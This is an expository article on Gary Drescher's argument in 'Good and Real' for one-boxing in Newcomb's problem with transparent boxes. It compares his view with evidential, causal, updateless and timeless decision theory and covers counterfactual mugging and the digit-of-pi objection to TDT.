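# Gary Drescher on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

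## Newcomb's problem and Drescher's account of choice

The transparent-boxes problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A chooser sees $1,000 in a small box and $1,000,000 in a large one, and may take either the large box alone or both. A predictor put the million there only because a simulation showed the chooser taking just the large box after seeing the million. The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that the chooser should take only the large box, even though the million is already visible and will stay there whatever the chooser does.

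The transparent-box case is a variant of Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the original, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

### The problem with an opaque box

In Newcomb's version, only the small box is transparent. The large box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the large box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this and knows that the contents can no longer change.

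| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, which is the basis of what philosophers call the dominance argument. Yet nearly everyone who one-boxes gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets a thousand. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) put the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which makes it possible to calculate the expected payoff of each choice.

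On evidential decision theory (EDT), one judges an action by how good one should expect the world to be, given that one takes it. The value of each outcome therefore gets as its weight the probability of the relevant state conditional on the action:

EV(A) = v(A and S₁) × p(S₁ | A) + v(A and S₂) × p(S₂ | A) + …

Here S₁ is "the large box is full" and S₂ is "the large box is empty". The large box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 99% likely to be empty given two-boxing.

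- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. It would still do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, the point at which the two options have equal expected payoffs.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), one judges an action by what it would cause. Taking one box or two does not affect what the predictor did earlier, so the chooser must use the same probability p that the large box is full when calculating the expected payoff of each option.

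- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If p is 0.99, the expected values on CDT are $990,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing. If p is 0.01, they are $10,000 and $11,000. The predictor's accuracy may influence p, but it doesn't change the $1,000 gap. A chooser who is confident of two-boxing, and so sets p at 0.01, expects $11,000 from two-boxing on either theory. The theories differ on what that same chooser would have got by one-boxing, which is $990,000 on EDT and $10,000 on CDT.

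Nozick used a different case to explain why someone might ignore so strong a correlation. He repeated it in a reply to readers of *Scientific American*, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man does not know which of two men was his father. One died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a bent for scholarship; the other did not carry the gene. The son would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball to live longer. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career does not affect who his father was. He concluded that a statistical link between an action and a state of the world is no reason to act unless the action influences the state.

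Of the first 148 reader letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### When the chooser can see the money

EDT recommends one-boxing when the large box is closed, but two-boxing when the box is transparent and the chooser sees $1,000,000 in it. If the chooser trusts their eyes, the probability that the box is full is already 1, and it remains 1 whichever action one conditions on. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. With a closed box, one-boxing was evidence that the box was full, but a chooser who can already see the money gains no further evidence from one-boxing.

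CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes when the boxes are transparent. This conflicts with the common view that CDT is the theory for two-boxers and EDT the theory for anyone impressed by the one-boxers' question, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* treats the case as important for that reason. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that followers of both theories tend to end up poor when they face transparent versions of the problem, because an accurate predictor foresees their choice and usually leaves the large box empty.

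Anyone who wants to one-box with transparent boxes therefore needs a reason that neither theory supplies. Schwarz, a philosopher who has taught the problem to undergraduates, found that few of the one-boxers in his class reasoned as EDT requires. Their argument was about the merits of committing oneself to one-boxing, and after some discussion many of them agreed that it also applied to transparent boxes. Greene's diagnosis is similar. He thinks that one-boxers are asking about theories while their opponents are asking about acts. The act of two-boxing causes a gain of $1,000, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent, but being a follower of a theory that recommends two-boxing causes the loss of a million. Greene observes that many defenders of one-boxing with transparent boxes work in fields related to artificial intelligence, and adds that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called such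 people "insane".

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who were among the first to set out causal decision theory, described a transparent version of the problem in 1978, before Drescher. In the passage that Greene quotes, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Nozick had come close in 1974, when he imagined a large box that is transparent on its far side, with somebody staring into it for a week before the choice. He doubted that this made any significant difference to the decision. Greene notes that when David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome mention transparency in this connection, they mean that a predictor can see through the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

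John Leslie (1991) also discussed the idea that one might secure something without causing it. He called something like this "quasi-causing" and applied it to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser had played twenty thousand times, often deciding at random at the last moment, and had always found that the predictor had foreseen the decision.

Drescher's new contributions seem to be a precise rule for the predictor and an argument, based on the nature of choice, for one-boxing under that rule. The rule is needed because visible contents could make the prediction circular. The chooser's action may depend on what is in the box, which depends on what the predictor expects the chooser to do. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, explained that the opaque lid prevents this in the ordinary problem by keeping the chooser from learning the result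 of the predictor's simulation, so the simulation doesn't need to predict its own outcome. For transparent boxes, he has the predictor simulate a single stipulated scene, in which the chooser looks and sees $1,000,000. The predictor fills the real box if the simulated chooser one-boxes and leaves it empty otherwise.

### Choice as a computation

Drescher came to these questions from artificial intelligence. His first book, *Made-Up Minds*, presented a learning program inspired by Jean Piaget's account of infant development. According to MDWiki's *Gary Drescher*, he was a visiting fellow in 2001 and 2002 at the Tufts University centre directed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He wrote *Good and Real* afterwards.

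Drescher's book defends the view that the universe is a deterministic machine, with all past and future events sitting in an unchanging four-dimensional space-time. Drescher holds that choice is real in such a universe, though many people think determinism makes it an illusion, or at least a waste of effort. His argument rests mostly on his definition of choice, which Clark quotes in the review *Good and Real* (2006). The book defines choice as a process of examining what would be the case if one took this or that action, and then selecting an action according to one's preferences about what would be the case. A deterministic machine can carry out that process. On Drescher's view, objecting that the agent did not really choose because the outcome was settled in advance is like objecting that a motor did not really exert force because its turning was settled in advance.

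In the 2009 talk, Drescher used a computer simulation to explain his slogan that inalterability does not imply futility. The program fixes the starting state of a small virtual world and the rule for calculating each later state, so events can go only one way. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It calculates that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. It wants the fruit, so it moves right. The program guaranteed that move from the start, but the agent's calculation was part of what produced it. An agent that fatalistically skipped the calculation would do worse. An engineer who wanted agents to reach their goals would therefore build them to deliberate, and natural selection would favour deliberators for the same reason.

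The agent never moves to the left, but it has to consider doing so, because considering the move is what keeps it from happening. *Good and Real* makes a similar point about crossing a street, which the online discussion *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* paraphrases roughly as follows. A rational pedestrian who has never walked into visible traffic may conclude that doing so is impossible for them. If they then stopped considering it, they would lose their reason for staying on the kerb. Deliberation needs hypotheses about actions that one will never take, and Drescher relies heavily on this when a chooser who can see a million dollars starts to wonder about two-boxing.

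A reader of the transcript argued that Drescher had made a logical error. The agent's acting otherwise may be incompatible with the actual laws and earlier state of the universe, but it does not follow that acting otherwise is impossible by itself. The reader concluded that the action is not inalterable, since it depends on the agent's choice. The reader thought that Drescher's main argument survived, which seems right. If the objection is sound, the case for fatalism is even weaker than Drescher allowed.

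### The raised hand

So far the account covers ordinary cases, where the agent's move causes it to get the fruit. Drescher next considers a case without this causal link. He asks his audience to suppose that the universe is deterministic, so only one history can follow from its total state at any moment. He then defines a predicate P, which is true of a total state if and only if that state and the laws of physics together imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later.

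Suppose he now decides, on a whim, that he would like P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago. If he raises his hand, he is certain to get his wish, because the state of the universe a billion years ago must have been one that leads by law to a raised hand, and so P was true of it. If he would rather P had been false, he is just as certain to get that by keeping his hand down.

Drescher has not changed the past by raising his hand, because P was never first false of that ancient state and later true of it. Nor has he caused anything in the past, since causes come before their effects. Still, he claims exactly as much choice about whether P was true as about whether his hand goes up. Someone who wanted P to have been true, but left the hand down because nobody can change the past, would be giving up a goal they could easily achieve. This is the same mistake the fatalist makes,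 since the future of a deterministic world is no more alterable than its past, yet nobody considers that a reason to walk off a cliff.

The example is hard to reject on its own terms, because anyone who holds the whole ancient state fixed while imagining the hand in the other position is imagining that the laws of physics fail. Still, there is some merit to the objection that P is a cheat because it is really a fact about a hand, described as a fact about the early universe.

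Drescher calls the link between hand and predicate a *subjunctive means-end relation*. An action stands in this relation to an outcome when the outcome would be the case if one took the action, whether or not the action causes it. Causal means, such as stepping right to get fruit, are one variety. In the talk he called it the "would be-if" relation. He mentioned that David Lewis and Judea Pearl had offered formal accounts of statements about what would be the case, but doubted that these were necessarily the right ones for making choices. He presented no formal account of his own, and said that the book's theory could be seen as a modified kind of evidentialism. Nobody wants to endorse the reasoning of Nozick's baseball player, who also acts for the sake of a past he cannot cause, so Drescher has to explain how his own account differs.

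### Back to the opaque box

In Drescher's telling of Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes a very detailed snapshot of the chooser's surroundings a few minutes beforehand and runs a simulation from it, faster than real time. The raised-hand reasoning then applies twice. The chooser takes only the large box if, and only if, the state of the world at the time of the snapshot was one that leads by physical law to one-boxing, and the predictor put in the million if, and only if, the state was of that sort. So if the chooser were to one-box, the million would be there, and if the chooser were to two-box, it would not. The chooser should therefore one-box for the sake of the million, even though doing so does not cause it to be there. P merely redescribes the later act, whereas the million is money in a box and needs a physical device, the predictor, to link it to the choice.

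The standard two-boxer reply is that the arrangement is rigged to punish rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher answers that the chooser, unlike the examinee, knows about the rigging before choosing and can take it into account. This will not persuade a determined two-boxer. Nozick had already remarked that people who accept the dominance argument fully expect to leave with $1,000 and still think two-boxing is the better choice.

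*Good and Real* also illustrates the full appeal of two-boxing with an imagined friend who can see into the large box. If you asked this friend which choice would leave you richer, the friend would tell you to take both boxes, whether the large box was full or empty. You know the advice before you hear it, so it seems you may as well follow it now. Nozick used an onlooker behind the glass to raise the same suspicion, that what somebody else can already see ought to settle the choice.

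On Drescher's account, the friend is wrong to treat the contents of the boxes as fixed and add $1,000. That sum would be right if the contents would be the same whichever way you chose, but Drescher uses the raised-hand argument to deny this. A friend who sees a full box is promising you $1,001,000, which nobody collects unless the predictor has made a mistake. This reply is easiest to defend while the friend doesn't tell you what is in the box. Once the friend says that the million is there, you are in the transparent-boxes problem, and Drescher has to maintain that the million would not have been there if you took both, even though you know that it is.

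## The argument in "Good and Real" for leaving the $1,000

Drescher's claim that the million would not have been there depends on exactly how the predictor decides what to put in the large box. In the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk, the rules of his main transparent case, the single-simulation version, come to this:

1. Before you choose, the predictor takes a snapshot of the state of the world around you and runs a simulation from it.
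2. The simulation presumes that you will see $1,000,000 in the large box, whether or not you really will.
3. If the simulated chooser takes only the large box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real one. If the simulated chooser takes both, the predictor leaves the real large box empty.
4. You look at both boxes and choose.

The predictor never simulates a chooser who sees an empty box, so your response to an empty box affects only what you take home, not what you are offered.

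A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the chooser might observe. The chooser might see the large box full or empty, so there are four policies. The table lists their payoffs with a perfect predictor. The policy names come from *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem*, a 2022 post by Dawn Drescher (not Gary).

| Policy | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | What the predictor does | Payoff |
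|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | One-box | One-box | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | One-box | Two-box | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Two-box | Two-box | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| Rebel | Two-box | One-box | Leaves it empty | $0 |

Nobody collects $1,001,000. The conformist does as well as the one-boxer because neither ever finds the large box empty. So under these rules, there is no reason to leave the $1,000 if the large box turns out to be empty.

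### Are the rules consistent?

Much of the later discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, where Drescher posted *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* in February 2010. The post was about a theory of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a reader replied that the transparent problem was itself incoherent, because nothing the predictor does can match the rebel's choice. If the predictor fills the large box, the rebel takes both boxes, so the large box should have been empty. If the predictor leaves it empty, the rebel takes only the large box, so it should have been full.

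Drescher answered that the rules do not require the real choice to match the simulated one. The prediction concerns only what the chooser would do on seeing the million. The simulated rebel takes both boxes, so the real rebel finds an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing. This behavior is foolish but not contradictory.

In 2011 another reader raised the opposite worry about the conformist, who one-boxes on seeing the million and takes both boxes on seeing an empty box. The conformist's choice will match whatever the predictor does, so the predictor seems to have no basis for deciding. Drescher replied, much as before, that leaving the box empty would be a mistake, even though the conformist would then take both boxes, because the conformist would have one-boxed on seeing the million. He compared the prediction to running the agent's source code with the sight of $1,000,000 as its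 input.

The reply answers both objections, but only under Drescher's version of the rules. Under a looser version, in which the predictor fills the box when it expects you to one-box, both objections apply again.

### The argument in steps

Suppose that you look and see the million. Drescher's reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The predictor put the million there if and only if the simulated chooser, on seeing a million, took only the large box.
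2. The simulation is accurate, so the simulated chooser did whatever the state of the world at the time of the snapshot leads you, by physical law, to do on seeing a million.
3. You do see a million. If you were to take both boxes, the earlier state would have been one that leads to two-boxing on seeing a million.
4. The simulation would then have shown two-boxing, and the predictor would have left the large box empty. You would get $1,000.
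5. If you were to take only the large box, the earlier state would have been one that leads to one-boxing on seeing a million. The large box would be full, and you would get $1,000,000.
6. You should therefore take only the large box.

Step 4 is the hardest to accept. Drescher says that the box would be empty "even though in fact it does" hold a million and even though that cannot change. He told his audience that he could not hope to argue decisively for such a counterintuitive prescription in a short talk. But he pointed out that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, because the predictor never shows a million to anyone who would take both boxes. Clark, in an otherwise admiring review, wrote that the book had not made the reasoning intuitive, at least on a first reading.

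Steps 3 and 4 also fit together awkwardly. Step 3 treats your two-boxing as a response to seeing a million, but step 4 concludes that there would have been no million to see. Someone who takes both boxes when the large one is empty may be a conformist, who would have left the $1,000 if the million had been there. So two-boxing alone doesn't show that you took both boxes in the simulation. For the argument to work, "if you were to take both boxes" must mean something like "if your way of choosing, given the sight of a million, led to taking both". Drescher's comparison with source code suggests that he would accept this reading. He would then be evaluating one line of a policy, which is a little different from evaluating an act in the situation you are actually in.

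### What stays fixed

Anyone who asks what would happen if they acted differently must decide which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary. Drescher illustrated this with an agent that has several numbered actions, each with a value equal to its number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7 and then considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the most valuable action, so it reasons that if it picked action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7. But action 6 is worth 6. The agent can avoid the contradiction by setting aside either the fact that it always picks the most valuable action or the value of action 6, but only the first helps it decide.

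In the transparent case, Drescher holds fixed the laws of physics, the predictor's rule and the accuracy of the simulation. He lets the earlier state of the world vary with your action, so the result of the simulation and the contents of the box vary too. Your observation of the million must also vary, because you would not have seen the money if it had not been there.

A causal decision theorist holds the past and present fixed, apart from the agent's own decision-making state, and lets only the action and its effects vary. The million then stays in the box, and two-boxing adds $1,000. This requires imagining that the simulation got the agent wrong. An evidential decision theorist keeps the observed million as evidence, which also favours two-boxing as long as the predictor has some chance of error. If the predictor is infallible, the calculation fails, because seeing the million and then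 taking both boxes has probability zero, and one cannot condition on such an event in the usual way.

Drescher described a fatalist who holds the future fixed as well. Since the future includes the agent's own action, the agent has nothing to choose between.

With a perfect predictor, nobody who sees the million takes both boxes, so anyone who asks what two-boxing would bring must imagine something false, either a mistaken simulation or an empty box. As Drescher wrote in a comment on Newcomb's problem, the crux is to justify inferring that if I took both boxes, the simulation would have done so too, rather than that it would have failed to match me. The raised-hand example is his best support for this inference, because there the past must vary with the act if the laws are to hold. But a causal theorist can answer that a small breach of physical law is harmless in an imagined case, whereas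 ignoring a million dollars in plain view is not. The argument seems unable to settle this without a theory of which imagined cases should guide choices.

### You might be the simulation

One argument for one-boxing avoids this dispute. If the simulation is detailed enough, you may be unable to tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. If you are simulated, taking only the large box causes the predictor to fill the real box, in the ordinary sense of "causes". *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that CDT followers and EDT followers would therefore both one-box once they took this possibility seriously, even if they thought it unlikely.

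The probability can indeed be small. Let q be your probability of being the simulated chooser, and suppose that you care only about what the real chooser wins. Suppose also that the real chooser would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one. If you are simulated, one-boxing raises the real chooser's winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If you are real, it costs $1,000. One-boxing is better when

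999,000 × q > 1,000 × (1 − q),

which holds whenever q is above one in a thousand.

Gary Drescher considers this line of thought in a footnote to *Good and Real*, but does not want to depend on it. Suppose the real chooser assumes that they are real. The assumption is true, even if the chooser has no justification for it, so anything that follows from it is also true. If it followed that two-boxing pays more, then two-boxing really would pay more for that person. Drescher therefore wants an argument for one-boxing that still holds for a chooser who is certain of being real.

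That seems the right ambition for his theory, but the footnote weakens the simpler argument less than it appears to. A homeowner who assumes without justification that there will be no fire this year may be right, and may correctly infer that insurance is a waste of money, but buying it is still sensible. Similarly, uncertainty about whether one is simulated could make one-boxing rational even if two-boxing would have paid the real chooser more.

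### Causation or correlation

Drescher's argument relies on the subjunctive means-end relation, which is supposed to fall somewhere between causation and correlation. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Good and Real* in April 2009, agreed with the book's conclusions but found this part unconvincing. He thought the relation behaved very much like causation, and could not see why anyone should treat it as more than a correlation unless it was equivalent to causation.

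If the relation is only a correlation, Drescher has to explain why Nozick's would-be scholar should not take up baseball to avoid having a gene. If the relation is causal, the choice causes something that happened before it, which Drescher denies.

McCluskey was willing to accept the causal alternative, in which one-boxing does cause the predictor to put the money in the box. On this view, the puzzle arises from a crude idea of when people choose. We may make a choice some time before we notice that it has become irrevocable. The choice could then come before the predictor's action, and causation could run forwards as usual. This explanation works best when the predictor takes the snapshot a few minutes beforehand. Drescher, discussing a different theory, mentioned the possibility of a snapshot taken before the agent was born, or before humans evolved. One-boxers could still expect to do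 better in that case, but it is hard to believe that they had already made their choice.

Readers on LessWrong who quoted McCluskey's review had the same difficulty with the subjunctive relation. One was troubled that neither causal nor evidential decision theorists seemed to have thought the book worth rebutting. Another saw the account as partial progress towards a solution and thought Drescher would probably agree.

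He probably wouldn't. According to the *Transcript* of the 2009 talk, Drescher offered his examples as test cases, together with the answers he thought a successful theory would give, and conceded that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation. The "modified evidentialist theory" that he found in the book would also have to differ a good deal from ordinary evidentialism, since ordinary evidentialists take both boxes once they can see the million.

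Drescher later proposed a "metacircular" way to decide which facts to keep. The agent compares different ways of setting facts aside and adopts whichever leads to the best outcome, provided the resulting choice is consistent with everything it knows. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does best by keeping the fact that it and the simulation work alike, and setting aside the facts about what they both choose. This gives the answer Drescher wanted, but choosing assumptions by the outcomes they lead to needs a good deal of defence. Drescher soon described the proposal as "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct".

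### When the large box is empty

*Good and Real* goes further in section 6.3, where Drescher argues that in some circumstances one should leave the $1,000 even when the large box is visibly empty. In his later summaries on LessWrong, this case, which he calls the dual-simulation version, has two simulations and a random event whose outcome the chooser has to deduce. A chooser who sees that the large box is empty knows that the event went against them. If it had gone the other way, they would have received the large reward, but only if they would give up the $1,000 now.

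Drescher argues for leaving the $1,000 on the grounds that the chooser should use the random event's original probabilities, even after learning its result. If the event is a fair coin toss, being willing to forfeit the $1,000 brings a one-half chance of gaining $1,000,000, worth $500,000, and a one-half chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $500. If the chooser instead takes the result into account, there is no chance of getting the million and the loss of $1,000 is certain.

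This requires more than the single-simulation version does. A chooser who leaves the $1,000 gets a million if the other box is full, but if it is empty they get nothing, and they know this before choosing. Pointing out that the million would be missing if they took both boxes no longer helps, because it is missing anyway. Drescher needs the further premise that an outcome still counts even if the chooser knows it did not happen.

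He holds that ordinary decisions already rely on this premise, because anyone who values a gamble gives weight to outcomes that turn out not to occur. He also thinks the forfeit is easier to justify if the random event is a quantum one and the many-worlds interpretation is true. The book defends that interpretation, on which both results occur in different branches of the universe, so the original probabilities describe something physically real. The chooser then gives up $1,000 in one branch for the sake of a million in another. Without many worlds, the argument depends on the comparison with ordinary gambles, which is imperfect because people normally stop giving weight to an outcome once they learn that it has not happened. Drescher later thought that counterfactual mugging, a case devised by Vladimir Nesov, made the same point more simply.

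### From the boxes to ethics

The book uses the transparent case to support an account of ethics. In the 2009 talk, Drescher began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and the other player nothing. Defecting causes a gain of $1 whatever the other player does. But Drescher argued that when both players are solving the same problem correctly, the other would cooperate if one did, so each should cooperate. He extended this to cases where the people you help are not the people who help you, and where you already know that others have cooperated. Helping is then like leaving the $1,000 when you can see the million, since you act for the sake of something you already have. The argument assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and knows that the others are,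 and Drescher said he knew of no entirely satisfactory way to extend it to people with more limited rationality.

In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong writer SilasBarta developed the idea into an account of where moral feelings come from. In the post's example, a predictor finds travellers dying in the desert and rescues only those who will pay one cent afterwards. Every survivor therefore pays, though paying brings no further benefit. SilasBarta argued that natural selection has similarly made us ready to act without a future benefit, and that we experience this readiness as a sense of what we ought to do. The post quotes Drescher's suspicion that selection favoured minds that recognise means-end relations "without insisting that they be causal". One reader objected that ordinary decision theory could explain the same behaviour if evolution had given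 people a dislike of breaking promises and a concern for their children.

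## The problem in updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2011

The dual-simulation version requires the chooser to give weight to an outcome that they know has not happened. Early in 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a case on LessWrong that has the same requirement but no boxes. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so the predictor asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

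Paying gains you nothing now. Before the toss, however, being disposed to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for being disposed to refuse. To rule out easy solutions, Nesov stipulated that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract to pay, and that you will never meet the predictor again. He also stipulated that the coin lands tails in almost every branch of the quantum universe, which removes Drescher's consolation that another version of you collects the prize.

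One reader defended paying by imagining the other result, in which the predictor says it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay. The reader argued that you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when asked.

Another reader imagined a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse. Let p be your prior probability of meeting the rival instead of Nesov's predictor. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Someone who pays because of the prior probabilities can't simply drop them after meeting Nesov's predictor, so the rival still matters. The case for paying therefore depends on a reasonable prior in which Nesov's predictor is more likely than the rival.

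### Wei Dai's answer

The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai set out what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009). Dai treats the agent as a program, S, whose input is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and whose output is an action. The universe is a larger program that runs S at certain points. When S receives an input, it looks for the places in the larger program where its output for that input makes a difference. It computes how the whole program would run for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

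Dai's program for counterfactual mugging starts the agent with $100. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, it works like this:

- After tails, the program runs S on the input "tails". If S pays, the agent loses $100.
- After heads, the program predicts what S would do on the input "tails". If S would pay, the agent gains $10,000.

The average final balances are:

- Paying: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
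- Refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

S learns from its input that the coin landed tails. But it uses the input only to work out which outcomes its answer affects, and its answer to "tails" also affects the outcome after heads, which depends on a prediction of that answer. A conventional agent would first set the probability of heads to zero, then compare a balance of $0 with one of $100, and refuse.

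UDT can still take evidence into account. Dai gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws one ball at a time. The agent states the probability that the next ball will be red and receives a score for accuracy. Its answer after seeing one red ball drawn affects its score only in the cases where the first ball was red, so the best answer is 4/9, the same as with ordinary updating. The two methods can give different answers when an agent's response to an observation also affects cases where the agent does not make that observation, as happens when somebody predicts the response.

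Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on what might be the solution to an open problem, and tentatively credited counterfactual mugging to Drescher. Dai replied that Nesov had devised both the case and the idea of solving it without updating. Drescher then wrote that the dual-simulation version in his book was similar, since he and Nesov both kept using the random event's original probabilities after learning the result. But he thought Nesov's case was better, because it needs only one simulation and the predictor tells the agent how the coin landed. He also welcomed the more formal analysis on LessWrong, since formalism was not his forte.

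### The transparent boxes as a program

The single-simulation version is easy to write in Dai's style:

```
def world():
    prediction = predict(S, "full")
    if prediction == "one-box":
        action = S("full")
        payout = 1000000 if action == "one-box" else 1001000
    else:
        action = S("empty")
        payout = 0 if action == "one-box" else 1000
```

Suppose S receives the input "full". Its answer to that input affects both the prediction and the choice. If S answers that it will one-box, the predictor fills the large box and the payout is $1,000,000. If S answers that it will two-box, the predictor leaves the large box empty, and the program skips the line that could have paid $1,001,000. The payout is then at most $1,000, so S one-boxes.

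S never calculates the value of two-boxing *given* that the million is there, the calculation that leads both CDT and EDT to recommend two-boxing. UDT also avoids the most awkward step in Drescher's argument, in which the chooser, looking at a million dollars, has to say that it would not be there if they took both boxes. S only has to compare a complete run of the program in which the box is full with another in which it is empty. A causal decision theorist will reply that the chooser already knows which run is real.

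### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky summarised his timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, also in August 2009. TDT uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action under CDT, one sets its value in the graph, leaves everything upstream unchanged, and recalculates everything downstream. Under TDT, one does the same with the output of the computation that the agent runs.

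Yudkowsky argued that causal graphs need to include the outputs of computations anyway. Suppose one calculator is on Mars and another is on Venus, and both are set to multiply 123 by 456. You may know exactly how both machines work without knowing the answer. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows, though neither machine affects the other. Since you already knew everything about their physical origins, the remaining link must be the result of the multiplication, which belongs upstream of both displays in the graph. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser and the simulation are like the two calculators. Setting their shared output to "two-box" changes both the act and the prediction.

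An agent that follows TDT also recalculates facts it has already observed, if they depend on its decision. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky illustrated this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a desert rescue like SilasBarta's but with a price of $100. A traveller who follows TDT pays on reaching town, reasoning that otherwise the driver would have left them in the desert. The same reasoning favours one-boxing when the million is visible. But Nesov's coin toss does not depend on anyone's decision, so an agent that follows TDT seems to hold the result fixed and keep the $100.

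Drescher thought TDT more promising than any other theory he knew, including his own. He pointed out that it could also define what would be the case if someone acted in a certain way, which his book had not formally defined. Under this definition, what would be the case is whatever is downstream of the agent's computation, wherever that computation runs. Drescher preferred to speak of a particular person's act instead of an abstract computation's output. In a prisoner's dilemma, he and Yudkowsky might share a computation at some level, but that computation would give no special weight to Drescher's winnings.

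### The digit of pi

A TDT agent must identify which other computations depend on its own decision computation, C. Yudkowsky defined a computation as dependent on C if supposing that C has a certain output lets one infer something new about that computation's output. In February 2010, Drescher used a new transparent case to show a flaw in this definition.

The predictor in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* runs two computations, D and E. D is the usual simulation, and is true if the chooser would one-box on seeing the million. E is true if a particular distant digit of pi is zero. The chooser knows the digit's position but cannot calculate its value, so gives E a probability of 0.1. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of D and E is true.

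You look and see the million. TDT then goes wrong as follows:

1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. If C's output is to one-box, D is true. E must then be false, so the digit is not zero.
3. If C's output is to two-box, D is false. E must then be true, so the digit is zero.
4. One can therefore infer E from C, which means that E depends on C by Yudkowsky's definition.
5. TDT treats the choice as determining the digit. If you want the digit to be zero badly enough, TDT tells you to take both boxes.

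Nobody can choose the digits of pi, so Drescher considered this decision plainly wrong. It can arise even without a wish for a zero. If the digit changes whenever the choice does, exactly one of D and E is true in either case and the large box stays full. Two-boxing then appears to pay $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000.

The actual payoffs are very different. Suppose that the chooser takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty:

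| On seeing a full box | Digit not zero (0.9) | Digit zero (0.1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

Under either policy, the digit is zero for one in ten people, so two-boxing does not help someone who wants a zero.

One reader was still tempted by the case at the bottom right of this table. In the original single-simulation version, no two-boxer ever finds the million. Here, one in ten does and leaves with more than any one-boxer, so the reader wondered why someone who has seen the money shouldn't take both boxes. Drescher answered that if you were to take both boxes, the large one would probably be empty, and he didn't pursue the old debate further. But the reader had found a real difference between the two versions, because Drescher could no longer say that nobody profits from taking both boxes.

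In effect, the digit reverses the prediction one time in ten, much as an unreliable predictor would. According to *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), Yudkowsky described the transparent case with an occasionally mistaken predictor as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The comparison seems apt, since the best argument for leaving the $1,000 now relies on an average that includes cases where the box is empty.

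### Repairing TDT

Yudkowsky agreed that the example had exposed an unfinished part of his theory. He considered drawing a graph of which mathematical facts make others true, but preferred to treat facts learned by mathematical reasoning differently from facts learned by observation. The chooser's only evidence that exactly one of D and E is true comes from looking at the box, so the box could go into the graph as a physical object downstream of both. Changing D would then change the box's contents without changing pi.

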